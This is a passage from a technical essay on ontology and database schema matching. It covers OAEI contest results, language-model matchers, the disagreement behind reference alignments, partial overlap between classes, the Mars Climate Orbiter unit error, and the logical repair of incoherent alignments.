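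The one-to-one rule suits the Anatomy task because a body part usually has one class in each ontology. On 15 of the 21 pairs in the Conference task, the same program had an F1 of 0.438. It found 32% of the correct correspondences because the ontologies used different names and modelling styles. A selection rule can't pick a pair that was never a candidate.

### Two uses of language models

Language models can recognise that two names mean the same thing even if they share no words. *Agent-OM* (2023) describes a matcher that uses language models throughout. A retrieval agent gathers information about each term, and a matching agent looks up the nearest terms in the other ontology and judges whether any of them is equivalent. In the 2025 contest, the matcher ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, considered three candidates per term and kept only matches that scored at least 0.9. For A:AcceptedPaper,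 it might retrieve B:Paper and B:Acceptance, and should answer that neither is equivalent.

Lushnei and colleagues, who presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, use a model much more sparingly. LogMap, a conventional matcher from 2011, does most of the matching, and the model judges only the pairs that LogMap marks as uncertain, of which there were 259 on Anatomy. For each pair, their program writes a short question that names both classes, a parent of each and any synonyms, and the model answers true or false. For example, the model has to judge whether "alveolus epithelium", a kind of lung epithelium in the mouse ontology, is the same as "Alveolar_Epithelium", a kind of epithelium in the human one.

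According to the reference, 165 of the 259 pairs were right and 94 were wrong. LogMap on its own accepted all 259. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the study, accepted 157 of the right pairs and rejected 70 of the wrong ones. This raised LogMap's precision on the whole task from 0.915 to 0.963 and its F1 from 0.880 to 0.898. Recall fell slightly because the model could only remove pairs LogMap had accepted, and it removed eight right ones. At the prices Lushnei and colleagues report, the 259 questions cost less than a cent.

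Over nine biomedical tasks the gain was smaller, from an average F1 of 0.737 to 0.749, and on two tasks F1 went down. The model did about as well as a simulated expert who gets one question in five wrong. Newer models were much better at rejecting wrong pairs. On Anatomy, Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected 32% of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash 41% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%.

A model's performance also depends on the form in which it receives an ontology. In a separate test, Rovai had Claude Opus 4 identify the axioms of nine ontologies. Its F1 was 0.431 when given only lists of names and 0.323 when given the raw OWL files, where it confused properties with classes and missed axioms that spanned several lines. With tools for querying the files, its F1 was 0.717.

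Because the contest's reference alignments are public, a model may have seen the answers in training. Lushnei and colleagues tested for this on one task by giving a model only the identifiers of the two classes, without names or context. The model did no better than chance, which is evidence against simple memorisation of the answer file, though they don't rule out other exposure. Vernie and Grabmair cite a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues, in which a prompting method that worked on contest tasks lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment. Macilenti and colleagues attributed the drop to the larger number of candidates and to pairs in which one concept is broader than the other.

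### The 2025 contest

The table compares both kinds of system in the 2025 contest with a baseline that accepts only identical names. "Hard recall" is the share of correct correspondences with differing names that a system found.

| System | Anatomy precision | Anatomy recall | Anatomy hard recall | Anatomy F1 | Conference F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0 | 0.766 | 0.53 |
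| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.602 | 0.881 | 0.64 |
| LogMap with a language model | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.588 | 0.899 | – |
| ALIN | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.700 | 0.912 | 0.65 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.698 | 0.920 | 0.61 |
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.820 | 0.941 | 0.63 |

On Anatomy, matching identical names finds 62% of the correct correspondences with almost no errors, so the programs differ mainly on the rest. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) notes that finding some of these requires medical background knowledge. Agent-OM came second on Anatomy in its first year, but on Conference it was behind ALIN, LogMap and Matcha.

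Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a "performance plateau" in this kind of task. Matcha had already led Anatomy with the same F1 of 0.941 in the 2023 round (OAEI, 2023). Scores on Conference have gone longer without improving. On the original version of the track's reference alignment, LogMap had an F1 of 0.68 in both 2013 and 2025. The best system of 2013, YAM++, scored 0.74, and no 2025 entrant got above 0.68. The organisers say that teams with established systems tend to work on new tasks instead of improving on old ones, which partly explains the plateau.

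The plateau is weak evidence about current language models, because most of the 2025 entrants were not built around one. Agent-OM used models from 2024, and the newest model that Lushnei and colleagues tried was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026), the next round again includes Anatomy but has no separate Conference task.

*AgentMap*, from July 2026, used GPT-4.1-mini, a model from April 2025, on three biomedical tasks and one about food. When a class had an equivalent in the other ontology, the system found it in 75% to 98% of cases. These figures are not comparable with F1, because every class in the test had a known answer. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Llama 3.1 or either of two Qwen2.5 models changed the results by less than three percentage points. Asking the model a single plain question about the same five candidates scored within about four points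 of the full system, so most of the success on equivalence came from retrieving good candidates. Song and colleagues report that accuracy dropped to between 17% and 51% when only a broader class was available.

### Who decides what is correct

The reference alignment may also lower scores. Three people made the original Conference reference and settled their differences by majority, and the usual scoring treats each of their decisions as certain. In *Conference v2.0* (2014), Cheatham and Hitzler checked these decisions with 13 people who knew about ontologies and academic conferences.

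They set aside 141 correspondences that all of the better matching systems had found, which were simple cases of equal names. For each of the remaining 168, the experts saw the two names with the related axioms in plain English and judged whether the names meant the same thing, answering yes or no. A majority accepted 106 of the 168. The experts were unanimous on only nine and split seven to six on 40. Even assuming they would have accepted all 141 easy cases, individual experts had F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.95 against the official reference.

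Cheatham and Hitzler then made a new version of the reference in which each correspondence carries the share of experts who accepted it. WelcomeTalk and "Welcome address" got 0.85, SocialEvent and "Social program" 0.69, and Attendee and Delegate 0.38. There are two ways to score a program against these numbers. The first counts a correspondence as right if at least half the experts accepted it. The second uses the shares directly. If b is the share of people who accept a correspondence and s is the program's confidence in it, then

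- true positives = the sum of b × s
- false positives = the sum of s − b, over correspondences where s is larger
- false negatives = the sum of b − s, over correspondences where b is larger

Suppose a program proposes the Attendee and SocialEvent pairs with confidence 1 and misses the WelcomeTalk pair. The original reference contains all three, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. By majority vote the Attendee pair is wrong, which makes precision, recall and F1 all 0.50. With the shares, true positives come to 0.38 + 0.69 = 1.07, false positives to 0.62 + 0.31 = 0.93 and false negatives to 0.85, so

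F1 = 2 × 1.07 / (2 × 1.07 + 0.93 + 0.85) ≈ 0.55

Most real systems gained from the change because they had missed many of the correspondences that the experts rejected. All 15 systems from 2013 had a higher F1 under majority scoring. In 2025, the F1 of the seven systems on Conference ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 on the original reference, but only from 0.66 to 0.70 under majority scoring and from 0.65 to 0.69 with the shares. LSMatch rose from 0.57 to 0.66 under majority scoring with the same output. More than half of the gap between the best and worst systems therefore depended on correspondences that people disagree about.

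Programs also score higher with shares if their confidence resembles human opinion. LogMap and YAM++ were among the top three systems of 2013 on the original reference but fell to the bottom three with the shares, because they gave many pairs with identical names a confidence of only 0.5 to 0.75.

This kind of reference is cheap to make. Cheatham and Hitzler asked 40 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the same 168 questions. Collecting the answers took less than two days and cost $134.40. Replacing the experts' answers with the workers' changed the systems' scores by at most 0.02.

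But the experts only voted on correspondences already in the reference, so the new version can downgrade old answers and cannot add new ones. This is a particular problem for matchers built on language models. In *Crowd-OM*, Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026) report that these matchers find more candidate correspondences that the references lack, and the usual scoring counts each of these as an error. They also argue that matching typically has "no persistent ground truth". For example, "NCI" usually stands for the National Cancer Institute, but to Australian researchers it more likely means the National Computational Infrastructure.

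Qiang and colleagues built a system that sends every disagreement between a program and the reference to a group of people, and gives more weight to the votes of those who do well on test questions. So far they have tried it only with simulated voters and on the assumption that the existing reference is right, so we don't know how many of the program's extra correspondences people would accept. If people accepted many of them, the precision of Agent-OM, which Qiang and colleagues also built, would rise.

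Cheatham and Hitzler attribute disagreement partly to purpose, since an alignment for searching several datasets has different requirements from one for logical reasoning. Treating Attendee and Delegate as equivalent does little harm in a search for participants' names, but it would cause errors in a program that bills every delegate if some attendees attend for free.

A vote also reflects only what the voters can see. If 13 people saw the name Reviewer on both sides, with no axiom to tell the two classes apart, most of them would probably accept the pair. A and B would discover the difference if they compared their lists of reviewers, because 40 of the names on A's list are missing from B's.

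## Partial overlap and the failures of schema matching

Comparing their lists would show A and B that B's Reviewer class is narrower than A's, not equivalent to it. Leaving the pair out of the alignment would lose the fact that 80 people belong to both classes. Any two classes that have members stand in exactly one of five relations:

| Relation of C to D | Members in both | Members only in C | Members only in D |
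|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent | yes | no | no |
| narrower | yes | no | yes |
| broader | yes | yes | no |
| overlapping | yes | yes | yes |
| disjoint | no | yes | yes |

If ten committee members wrote no reviews, the two Reviewer classes would overlap instead. A's papers and B's people are disjoint.

Each relation allows different conclusions. Because B's class is narrower, A can add all of B's Reviewers to its own list, and B can rule out anyone A has ruled out. If two classes are disjoint, a member of one can't be a member of the other. Partial overlap allows no conclusion about any particular person, so an agent that receives a name still has to ask or look up whether that person belongs to its own class.

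### What a false equivalence costs

Suppose both agents treat the two classes as equivalent, and each asks the other to write to all reviewers. The last two rows of the table show a variant where ten committee members wrote no reviews, so the classes share only 70 people.

| True relation | Request from | People meant | People reached | Missed | Wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's class is narrower | A | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
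| B's class is narrower | B | 80 | 120 | 0 | 40 |
| the classes overlap | A | 120 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| the classes overlap | B | 80 | 120 | 10 | 50 |

In the first row, precision is 1 and recall is 80/120, or 0.67. In the second, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. With partial overlap, both are below 1 in both directions. For A's request, precision is 70/80, or 0.88, and recall is 70/120, or 0.58. B reaches 80 people both here and in the first row, so A couldn't tell from the total which kind of error had occurred.

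The word "not" reverses the direction of the error. Suppose 500 people attend the conference, including all the reviewers, and A asks B to invite everyone who is not a reviewer to a training session. A means 380 people, but B invites 420, wrongly including the 40 outside experts whom the same false equivalence left out of the thanks.

### Complex correspondences

A correspondence between single terms can be true and still lose information. A's AcceptedPaper is narrower than B's Paper. If A sends B a list of 100 accepted papers, B can correctly store all of them as papers, but it loses the fact that they were accepted. The complex correspondence keeps it:

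A:AcceptedPaper ≡ B:Paper ⊓ ∃B:hasDecision.B:Acceptance

For each paper on the list, B now stores a paper and a decision that belongs to Acceptance, with placeholders for any decision details that A did not send. In the other direction, B selects the papers with at least one acceptance and sends them to A as accepted papers. Complex correspondences can also be subtly wrong. If B keeps old decisions, a paper that the committee accepted conditionally and later rejected still satisfies the expression, although A would not list it.

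An expression can also replace a partial match with an exact one. If B's database records who wrote each review, then

A:Reviewer ≡ B:Person ⊓ ∃B:wrote.B:Review

and B can thank all 120 people. If B has no record of the outside experts, no expression will recover them. Other complex correspondences contain calculations, such as multiplying the web shop's price by a tax rate.

In some domains, complex correspondences outnumber simple ones. OAEI's Complex track lists 19 simple and 48 complex correspondences between two geoscience ontologies, and 15 simple and 83 complex ones between two sources on the history of slavery.

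Programs rarely find complex correspondences. On the conference ontologies in 2025, Matcha was the only entrant, and none of its complex correspondences was right. All of them used the intersection operator ⊓, in some cases to join a class directly to a property. The contest's format does not allow this, because "paper and has-decision" does not describe a class. The property must first be turned into a class, such as ∃hasDecision.Acceptance, the class of things that have an acceptance as a decision.

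On the other datasets, the organisers gave partial credit. One method represents each correspondence as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn it into the reference. Matcha had the best overall F1 by this method, but this may be because it produced many simple correspondences (OAEI, 2025).

In one biomedical task, programs had to define observable traits, such as "decreased circulating cortisol level", by combining terms from several ontologies, including ones for chemicals and anatomy. For traits of mammals, 24% of Matcha's roughly 10,000 definitions used exactly the right set of classes, and 33% used none of the right ones. For human traits, only 14% used the right set. A definition with the right classes can still be wrong, because the program also has to combine them correctly.

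### Matching product classifications

Equivalence can be rare between industrial product classifications such as eClass and UNSPSC, which companies use to sort products into thousands of classes. In 2025 the OAEI contest introduced a track called Beyond Equivalence, in which programs had to identify all five types of relation in ten datasets. Five of the datasets pair product classifications, and the others cover subjects such as diseases, groceries and literature. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues count 329 equivalences and 55,573 overlaps between eClass and UNSPSC. They give no counts of disjoint pairs for any dataset, although disjointness is one of the five types.

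Differences of perspective can produce many overlaps. Suppose one classification sorts screws into 10 classes by material and another into 20 classes by use. If people use every material for every purpose, all 200 pairs of classes overlap and none are equivalent.

The five programs' average F1 on the product classifications ranged from 0.14% to 9.13%. MDMapper had the highest average, nearly all of it from one pair, ETIM and eClass, on which it scored 44%. Almost two thirds of the reference correspondences for that pair are equivalences. MDMapper also scored highest on eClass and UNSPSC, at 0.21%.

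Much of the reason for these low scores is that so few of the relations are equivalences. A program that found all 329 equivalences between eClass and UNSPSC, made no errors and ignored the other relations would have a recall of 0.6% and an F1 of 1.1%. The programs tested scored even lower. The organisers also tried a more lenient measure, which replaces each class with the set of classes below it and gives credit when the proposed and correct sets overlap. MDMapper's average on the product classifications rose only to 12.7%. On the other five datasets, the programs' ordinary F1 averaged between 12% and 31%.

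Agent-OM and the language-model version of LogMap did not enter this track, so its results reveal little about current language models. The drop that *AgentMap* reported when only a broader class was available suggests that language models also do worse on these relations. In *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025*, Liu, Hansen and Grode (2025) plan to use language models to predict which relation holds between two classes.

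Liu and colleagues also argue that scoring only equivalences can penalise programs for finding other kinds of correct correspondences. They attribute a fall in MDMapper's F1 on Anatomy, from 0.903 to 0.889, to this effect. But Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that they removed non-equivalence correspondences before scoring Anatomy, so the drop may have another cause.

### Why shared words mislead

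A shared word is good evidence that two classes concern the same topic, but weak evidence that they are equivalent. "Accepted paper" and "paper author" each share one of two distinct words with "paper", so the word-stem score from the small example gives both pairs 0.5, even though an accepted paper is a paper and a paper author is a person. The last word of an English compound usually names the kind of thing and the earlier words qualify it, but a program that only counts words doesn't take their order into account.

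The contest's Circular Economy track shows the effect on real ontologies. It matches an ontology about reusing materials and products, with 214 classes, to two larger ones, one on bio-based products and the other on materials. The reported scores imply that only 45 of the roughly 348,000 possible pairs are correct. LogMap had the highest F1, 0.65, but half of the matches it proposed were wrong.

Matcha originally proposed 39 correct pairs and 222 wrong ones, and the pairs with the highest confidence were all wrong. Dropping every pair with a confidence below 0.9 removed 176 of the wrong pairs and none of the correct ones, which raised precision from 0.15 to 0.46.

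The organisers examined the incorrect matches and found four causes: identical names, similar spelling, synonyms and a shared word. All four programs made errors because of a shared word. According to OAEI (2025), when two different things had the same name, most or all of the programs matched them. Agreement between programs is therefore weak evidence for a match, because they may all have relied on the name. Agent-OM, which uses a commercial language model, had a precision of 0.47, and some of its errors came from matching words that can be synonyms but had different meanings in the two ontologies.

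### Typical failures in databases

Database schemas rarely contain axioms that could expose a false match. A program can at best approximate the right mapping because so much of a schema's meaning is unstated, according to *Semantic Heterogeneity*, a University of Washington description of a research project that Alon Halevy began. Recent tests show some of the ways this approximation fails.

A schema matcher can pair a column with one of the same name in the wrong table. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram, 2026) describes a language-model system that made this error with a currency column. Restricting the search for each source table to one assigned target table fixed the error, but it also broke the match for an invoice number in the same source table, because the correct target column was outside the assigned table.

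Opaque names cause the opposite problem, since they give a program too little to compare. Diouan, Ferey and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Relationships in Data Lakes Using Large Language Models*, worked with public-housing records in which a building's construction date appears as "ggdtconstruct" in one table and "date_construction" in another. The first stores dates in the form 20022506 and the second as 1996-06-17. A language model wrote a short description of each column, using a business dictionary that defined "dt" as date, for example. With these descriptions, the right column was among the first five suggestions 82% of the time, up from 65%. The reported scores are all close to multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test used 17 columns and that the improvement was three columns.

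Unstated units can cause errors even when columns are matched correctly. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, found that conventional conversion code accepted an album duration of "2000" as minutes, which would be 33 hours of music. The value was probably in seconds, or about 33 minutes. A test that scores only column matches would miss this error, because the duration columns do correspond.

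Codes in the data can be homonyms, with the same code identifying different things in different datasets. *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (Monka, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) describes two vehicle catalogues at Bosch, one of which had renumbered its vehicles, so the same internal code could refer to a different vehicle in each. A rule that required equal codes then returned plausible but wrong candidates, and because the list of candidates wasn't empty, there was no sign of failure. Public abbreviations are easier to map. In Steiner and Bizer's test, GPT-5.2 mapped video-game platforms, music genres and other categories to standard terms, such as "PS4" to "PlayStation 4", and covered 92% of the values it was given.

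Finally, records can cover different periods or group things at different levels. Monka and colleagues describe a Fiat Panda that one catalogue lists with the years 1991–1996 and a 1,000 cubic centimetre engine, and another with a build date of 20 August 1993 and a 1.0 litre engine. Neither pair of values is equal as written, so a program has to convert the engine size and check that the date falls within the range. One source record can also correspond to many variants in the other catalogue, with an average of 8.3 for one make of car, so a one-to-one rule would find at most an eighth of that make's matches.

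### The Mars Climate Orbiter

People often cite the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 as a case of mismatched units. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* correctly reported that engineers had mistaken pound-seconds for newton-seconds, and it put the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) adds the important detail that a written interface specification required newton-seconds.

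The spacecraft used flywheels to control its orientation and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigation team. It used pound-seconds, but the navigation team's software read the numbers as newton-seconds, as the specification required. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so an entry of 10 meant 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software treated it as 10 newton-seconds.

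The firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, so the small errors accumulated over the nine-month journey. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest approach. Investigators later used the corrected numbers to estimate that the closest approach was 57 kilometres, below the lowest survivable altitude of 80 kilometres.

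In the terms of matching, the two sides had the right correspondence between the right fields and agreed on the concept of impulse. They also had an agreed unit, but the sender's software did not follow the agreement. The data needed the conversion

impulse in newton-seconds = 4.45 × number in the file

and the navigation software used the number unchanged. This was a failure to implement a shared definition. A matching program that compared the written specifications would have found nothing wrong.

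Checks on the data could have found the error. The spacecraft's own software used the correct units and routinely sent the velocity changes it calculated to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA concluded that an early comparison with tracking data might have exposed the problem. It also found that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software end to end.

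The navigators noticed in April 1999 that something was wrong with the numbers. But they could not measure most of the thrust directly, because it was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of using the formal procedure for reporting anomalies, and did not resolve them before the spacecraft reached Mars.

### Language models on company data

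Steiner and Bizer have the strongest result in favour of language models. GPT-5.2 found all 67 correct column matches in nine datasets about games, companies and music, the same number that graduate students found by hand. It matched even columns with names such as "Attribute_1" by looking at their values, and could, for instance, tell a company's assets from its revenue by the size of the numbers. A conventional matcher that compared column names had an average F1 of 0.32.

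However, the test conditions were favourable. Each dataset was a single table with 5 to 10 columns, the topics were well known, and the model received a written description of each target column. Steiner and Bizer say their method does not cover data spread over several tables, correspondences between one column and several, or aggregated values.

Kirlik and colleagues at the company Tessera Labs tested their own system on 41 tasks. Restricting each search to one table raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on one medical task and lowered it by 52 on a task built from database views. They therefore ran the system with and without this restriction and had a language model choose between the answers for the 26% of columns where the two runs disagreed. The top-ranked answer was then right for 91.5% of columns on average, at a cost of about one cent per column.

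Two earlier tests compared public and private data more directly, on the related task of labelling what a column contains. *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks* (2024) reports scores about 10% lower on a company's tables of concerts and other events than earlier work reported on public data. *Mind the Data Gap* (2024) also found considerably worse results on the same company's data. Both used models that are now old.

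Monka and colleagues used newer models on a harder task, matching individual vehicle records. For one make of car, GPT-5.4 mini had an F1 of 0.21 on the raw records. Selecting the relevant columns and converting units raised this to 0.32. Discarding every candidate that broke a fixed rule, such as that engine codes must agree, raised it to 0.60. Further adjustments raised it to 0.63.

They also built an artificial test in which the most similar names were deliberately wrong. In one case the correct record had a text similarity of 0.34 and each of three wrong ones had 0.75. Without the rules, only about 10% of the answers satisfied the fixed constraints, both with the full GPT-5.4 and with each of two smaller versions. A larger model could not help much when the search had already left the right record off its shortlist. With the rules, every answer satisfied the constraints because the system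 discarded any that did not. On average over seven makes, a third of the answers still missed at least one correct record.

The rules also have to be correct. When Monka and colleagues had a language model write them, it usually chose the right columns but made mistakes in the conversions. It once left out the conversion from cubic centimetres to litres, and another time added a needless substitution that broke an otherwise exact match on engine codes.

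### When an approximate match is enough

Many tasks don't need an exact correspondence. If an analyst is looking for tables about buildings, a list of five columns that usually includes the right one saves time, and each wrong one takes a few seconds to reject. Diouan and colleagues designed their system for this use, with a person checking its suggestions. On this view, the low scores on product classifications matter less than they appear to, because a buyer searching for screws can ignore a few irrelevant results.

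Whether user review improves a matching can depend on how accurate the user is. In the OAEI contest's interactive track, programs ask a simulated user whether proposed correspondences are right. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that one program, ALIN, had an F1 of 0.67 on the conference ontologies without a user and 0.79 with a user who always answered correctly. When the user got 30% of the answers wrong, F1 fell to 0.57. Most of the pairs ALIN asked about were wrong, so at this error rate only 24% of the user's "yes" answers were correct.

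An approximate match that no one reviews is safe if its errors fall in a harmless direction and do not accumulate. Sending extra thank-you notes is harmless, but granting extra access to confidential submissions is not. Each error in the Orbiter's thruster data was small, but the navigation software added up hundreds of them.

Agents that accept an approximate match still need the true relation between their classes to know the direction of the error. If B had recorded that its Reviewer class was narrower than A's, B could have told A that it could reach only the reviewers on the programme committee. A could then have thanked the other 40 itself. If B had recorded only that the classes overlapped, it would also have had to check which committee members had written reviews.

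## Errors that appear only when correspondences are combined

Agents A and B can mistakenly treat their Reviewer classes as equivalent for months without any program reporting an error. The mistake may be discovered when they add a second correspondence. A reasoner can then combine the two correspondences with the axioms of both ontologies and reach a conclusion that one of the agents rejects.

### A contradiction from two correspondences

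Suppose A's ontology has a class ExternalReviewer for the 40 outside experts, with two axioms:

A:ExternalReviewer ⊑ A:Reviewer

A:ExternalReviewer ⊓ A:CommitteeMember ⊑ ⊥

The second axiom means that nobody is both an external reviewer and a committee member. B's ontology has one axiom, B:Reviewer ⊑ B:CommitteeMember. A program that compares names proposes two equivalences:

c₁: A:Reviewer ≡ B:Reviewer

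c₂: A:CommitteeMember ≡ B:CommitteeMember

Here c₁ is wrong and c₂ is right, since both agents use "committee member" for the same 80 people. A reasoner that loads both ontologies and both correspondences can derive the following:

1. Every A:ExternalReviewer is an A:Reviewer, by A's first axiom.
2. Every A:Reviewer is a B:Reviewer, by c₁.
3. Every B:Reviewer is a B:CommitteeMember, by B's axiom.
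4. Every B:CommitteeMember is an A:CommitteeMember, by c₂.
5. So every A:ExternalReviewer is an A:CommitteeMember.
6. Nothing is both, by A's second axiom.
7. So A:ExternalReviewer ⊑ ⊥, and the class can have no members.

This result requires both correspondences, because step 2 depends on c₁ and step 4 depends on c₂. An alignment is coherent if every class in the joined ontologies can have members, so this one is incoherent. An empty class is not a contradiction in itself, but the joined system becomes contradictory as soon as A loads its record that Lee is an external reviewer. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the system can then also prove that paper 17 was rejected.

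Now suppose A's author never wrote the disjointness axiom. Steps 1 to 5 still hold, and nothing contradicts them. But steps 2 to 4 give A a new conclusion in its own vocabulary:

A:Reviewer ⊑ A:CommitteeMember

This is a conservativity violation because A's ontology alone does not imply it. Merging two logics caused the same kind of change to the word "not". If A acts on this conclusion, the 40 outside experts will receive the committee's confidential minutes. Step 5 is a second violation caused by the same wrong correspondence.

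A weaker statement in place of c₁ cures both problems:

B:Reviewer ⊑ A:Reviewer

Step 2 now fails because the statement runs in the other direction. To rule out other derivations of the unwanted conclusions, we need only one situation in which those conclusions are false and all the axioms and correspondences are true, and the actual conference is one. A has 120 reviewers, of whom 40 are external and 80 are committee members, and B's two classes both contain those 80. A can still conclude that everyone on B's list of reviewers belongs on A's list, which it could not do if a program had deleted c₁.

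### Two ways to interpret an alignment

The derivation treated the two ontologies and the alignment as one large theory about one set of things. Zimmermann and Euzenat (2006) call this the simple semantics in *Three Semantics for Distributed Systems and Their Relations with Alignment Composition*. It is practical because an ordinary OWL reasoner can handle the usual relations between OWL classes. Its weakness is that a contradiction anywhere lets every agent prove anything, so B is affected even if only A's database is inconsistent.

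Borgida and Serafini (2003), in *Distributed Description Logics*, proposed keeping the theories apart. Each agent has its own domain of things, and a relation r translates things in one domain to things in the other. One thing may have several translations. Serafini and Tamilin, in *Local tableaux for reasoning in distributed description logics*, give the example of a person called John who attends two schools and therefore corresponds to two student records. Directed bridge rules connect the classes. From B to A there are two kinds:

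- An into-rule from B:C to A:D requires r(B:C) ⊆ A:D. Whatever B calls a C, A will count as a D.
- An onto-rule from B:C to A:D requires r(B:C) ⊇ A:D. Everything A calls a D is the translation of something B calls a C.

A rule from B to A expresses A's view of B's terms. It can change what A concludes but has no effect on B. An agent is unaffected by the others if it has no incoming rules or if its incoming rules are all of one kind. A contradiction in one ontology does not automatically spread to the others, because the definitions include special interpretations that satisfy all the axioms of an inconsistent ontology.

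Keeping the theories separate does not by itself prevent the error about reviewers. Suppose A adopts an onto-rule from B:Reviewer to A:Reviewer and an into-rule from B:CommitteeMember to A:CommitteeMember. In Serafini and Tamilin's method, A's reasoner tests the unwanted conclusion that all A's reviewers are committee members by trying to construct a reviewer who is not on the committee. This person must be the translation of one of B's reviewers, by the onto-rule, and that reviewer cannot be one of B's committee members, by the into-rule. A therefore asks B whether B could have a reviewer who is not a committee member, and B's reasoner finds that it could not. So A draws the unwanted conclusion, as it did in the merged theory. If A had adopted only into-rules, including one from B:Reviewer to A:Reviewer, it would have recorded the true relation without drawing that conclusion.

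The same mechanism can give an agent a conclusion that is true. Serafini and Tamilin connect an international classification of occupations to WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which "engineer" and "worker" are on the same level. Their bridge rules carry over to WordNet the classification's conclusion that every engineer is a worker. By definition this is a conservativity violation, but few people would want to repair it. A violation shows that the alignment has changed what can be inferred from one ontology, and somebody still has to decide whether the change is an improvement.

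Zimmermann and Euzenat also describe a compromise in which each ontology keeps its own domain, and functions map all the domains into a shared global one. Two records of a child at different ages, with different heights, can then stand for one person in the global domain. *Integrated distributed description logics* develops this idea and reports that the alignment can never make a class in a local ontology impossible to fill if the ontologies contain no statements about individuals and the correspondences only state that one class is included in another. In our example, Lee, an external reviewer, and Osei, a committee member, could map to the same global person. Both equivalences would then be true in the global domain while A's disjointness axiom remained true in A's own, so no reasoner would report the disagreement.

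### Repair by minimal removal

When a reasoner finds an incoherence, a repair program must select which correspondences to remove. It first looks for conflict sets, the minimal groups of correspondences that make it impossible for some class to have members. The example has one, {c₁, c₂}. The program then removes at least one correspondence from every conflict set, and removes none needlessly. *Alignment Incoherence in Ontology Matching* (Meilicke, 2011) calls the removed correspondences a "diagnosis", a term borrowed from the theory of finding faults in systems. Meilicke's *Home of the ALCOMO system* describes a program that works this way and detects every incoherence that can arise in a large family of ontology languages.

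Several diagnoses are usually possible, and programs choose among them by confidence. Suppose correspondence a has confidence 0.8, b and c have 0.6 each, and the conflict sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. A program that considers the most confident correspondences first keeps a and drops b and c. A program that minimises the total confidence removed drops only a, losing 0.8 instead of 1.2. Both removals are minimal, since restoring any dropped correspondence would bring back a conflict. Finding the removal that loses the least confidence is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Santos, Faria and colleagues (2015) note that alignments of large ontologies are often incoherent. In *Ontology Alignment Repair through Modularization and Confidence-Based Heuristics*, they use modules of the ontologies and confidence scores to make repair manageable.

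OAEI's *Mapping repair in the large biomedical ontologies* reports that in the 2012 contest, the alignment from one system, ServOMap, left 48,743 classes (27%) unable to have members when it joined an anatomy ontology, FMA, to the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus. The alignment from LogMap, which has a repair step, left nine such classes.

### The 2025 counts

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues counted logical problems in each system's 21 alignments for the Conference track. A consistency violation is, roughly, a class that the alignment prevents from having any members.

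| System | Precision | Recall | Incoherent alignments (of 21) | Conservativity violations | Consistency violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 | 101 | 136 |
| Matcha | 0.77 | 0.53 | 9 | 90 | 115 |
| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 7 | 111 | 107 |
| MDMapper | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3 | 81 | 39 |
| LogMapLt | 0.68 | 0.47 | 3 | 97 | 18 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

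Agent-OM, the matcher built on language models, had the most consistency violations. They were concentrated in its eight incoherent alignments, which averaged 17 violations each. The number of violations can exceed the number of wrong correspondences, because one wrong correspondence can make it impossible for a class and all its subclasses to have any members.

The effect of repair is clearest when LogMap is compared with LogMapLt, its lightweight variant, which relies on string matching. LogMapLt found fewer of the correct correspondences but caused more than four times as many conservativity violations. LSMatch had the fewest violations of all because it matches little beyond identical names, which leaves a reasoner few correspondences to combine.

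On the larger Anatomy task, only LogMap and three of its variants, one of which consults a language model, produced coherent alignments. Matcha's alignment was incoherent, although it had the highest F1 and 95% of its correspondences were right. The incoherence matters little to a user who looks up body parts one at a time, but a program that reasons over the joined ontologies may be unable to use the alignment without repair.

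### Can logic find misunderstandings?

The derivation about external reviewers suggests that a reasoner could find misunderstandings no one has noticed, but there are three serious objections to relying on it.

A contradiction does not reveal which correspondence is wrong. In the example, we could keep the false c₁ and weaken the true c₂ to A:CommitteeMember ⊑ B:CommitteeMember. The result would be coherent and free of conservativity violations, because B's committee could then be larger than A's. But B would still thank only 80 people. Confidence scores help only if the false correspondence scores lower than the true one. If we average the scores for names and shared members, as before, the reviewer pair gets 0.83 and the committee pair 1.0, so a program would correctly delete the reviewer pair. But if B had called its class PCMember and the program compared only names, the committee pair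 would share one of three word stems and score 0.33. The program would then delete the true correspondence instead.

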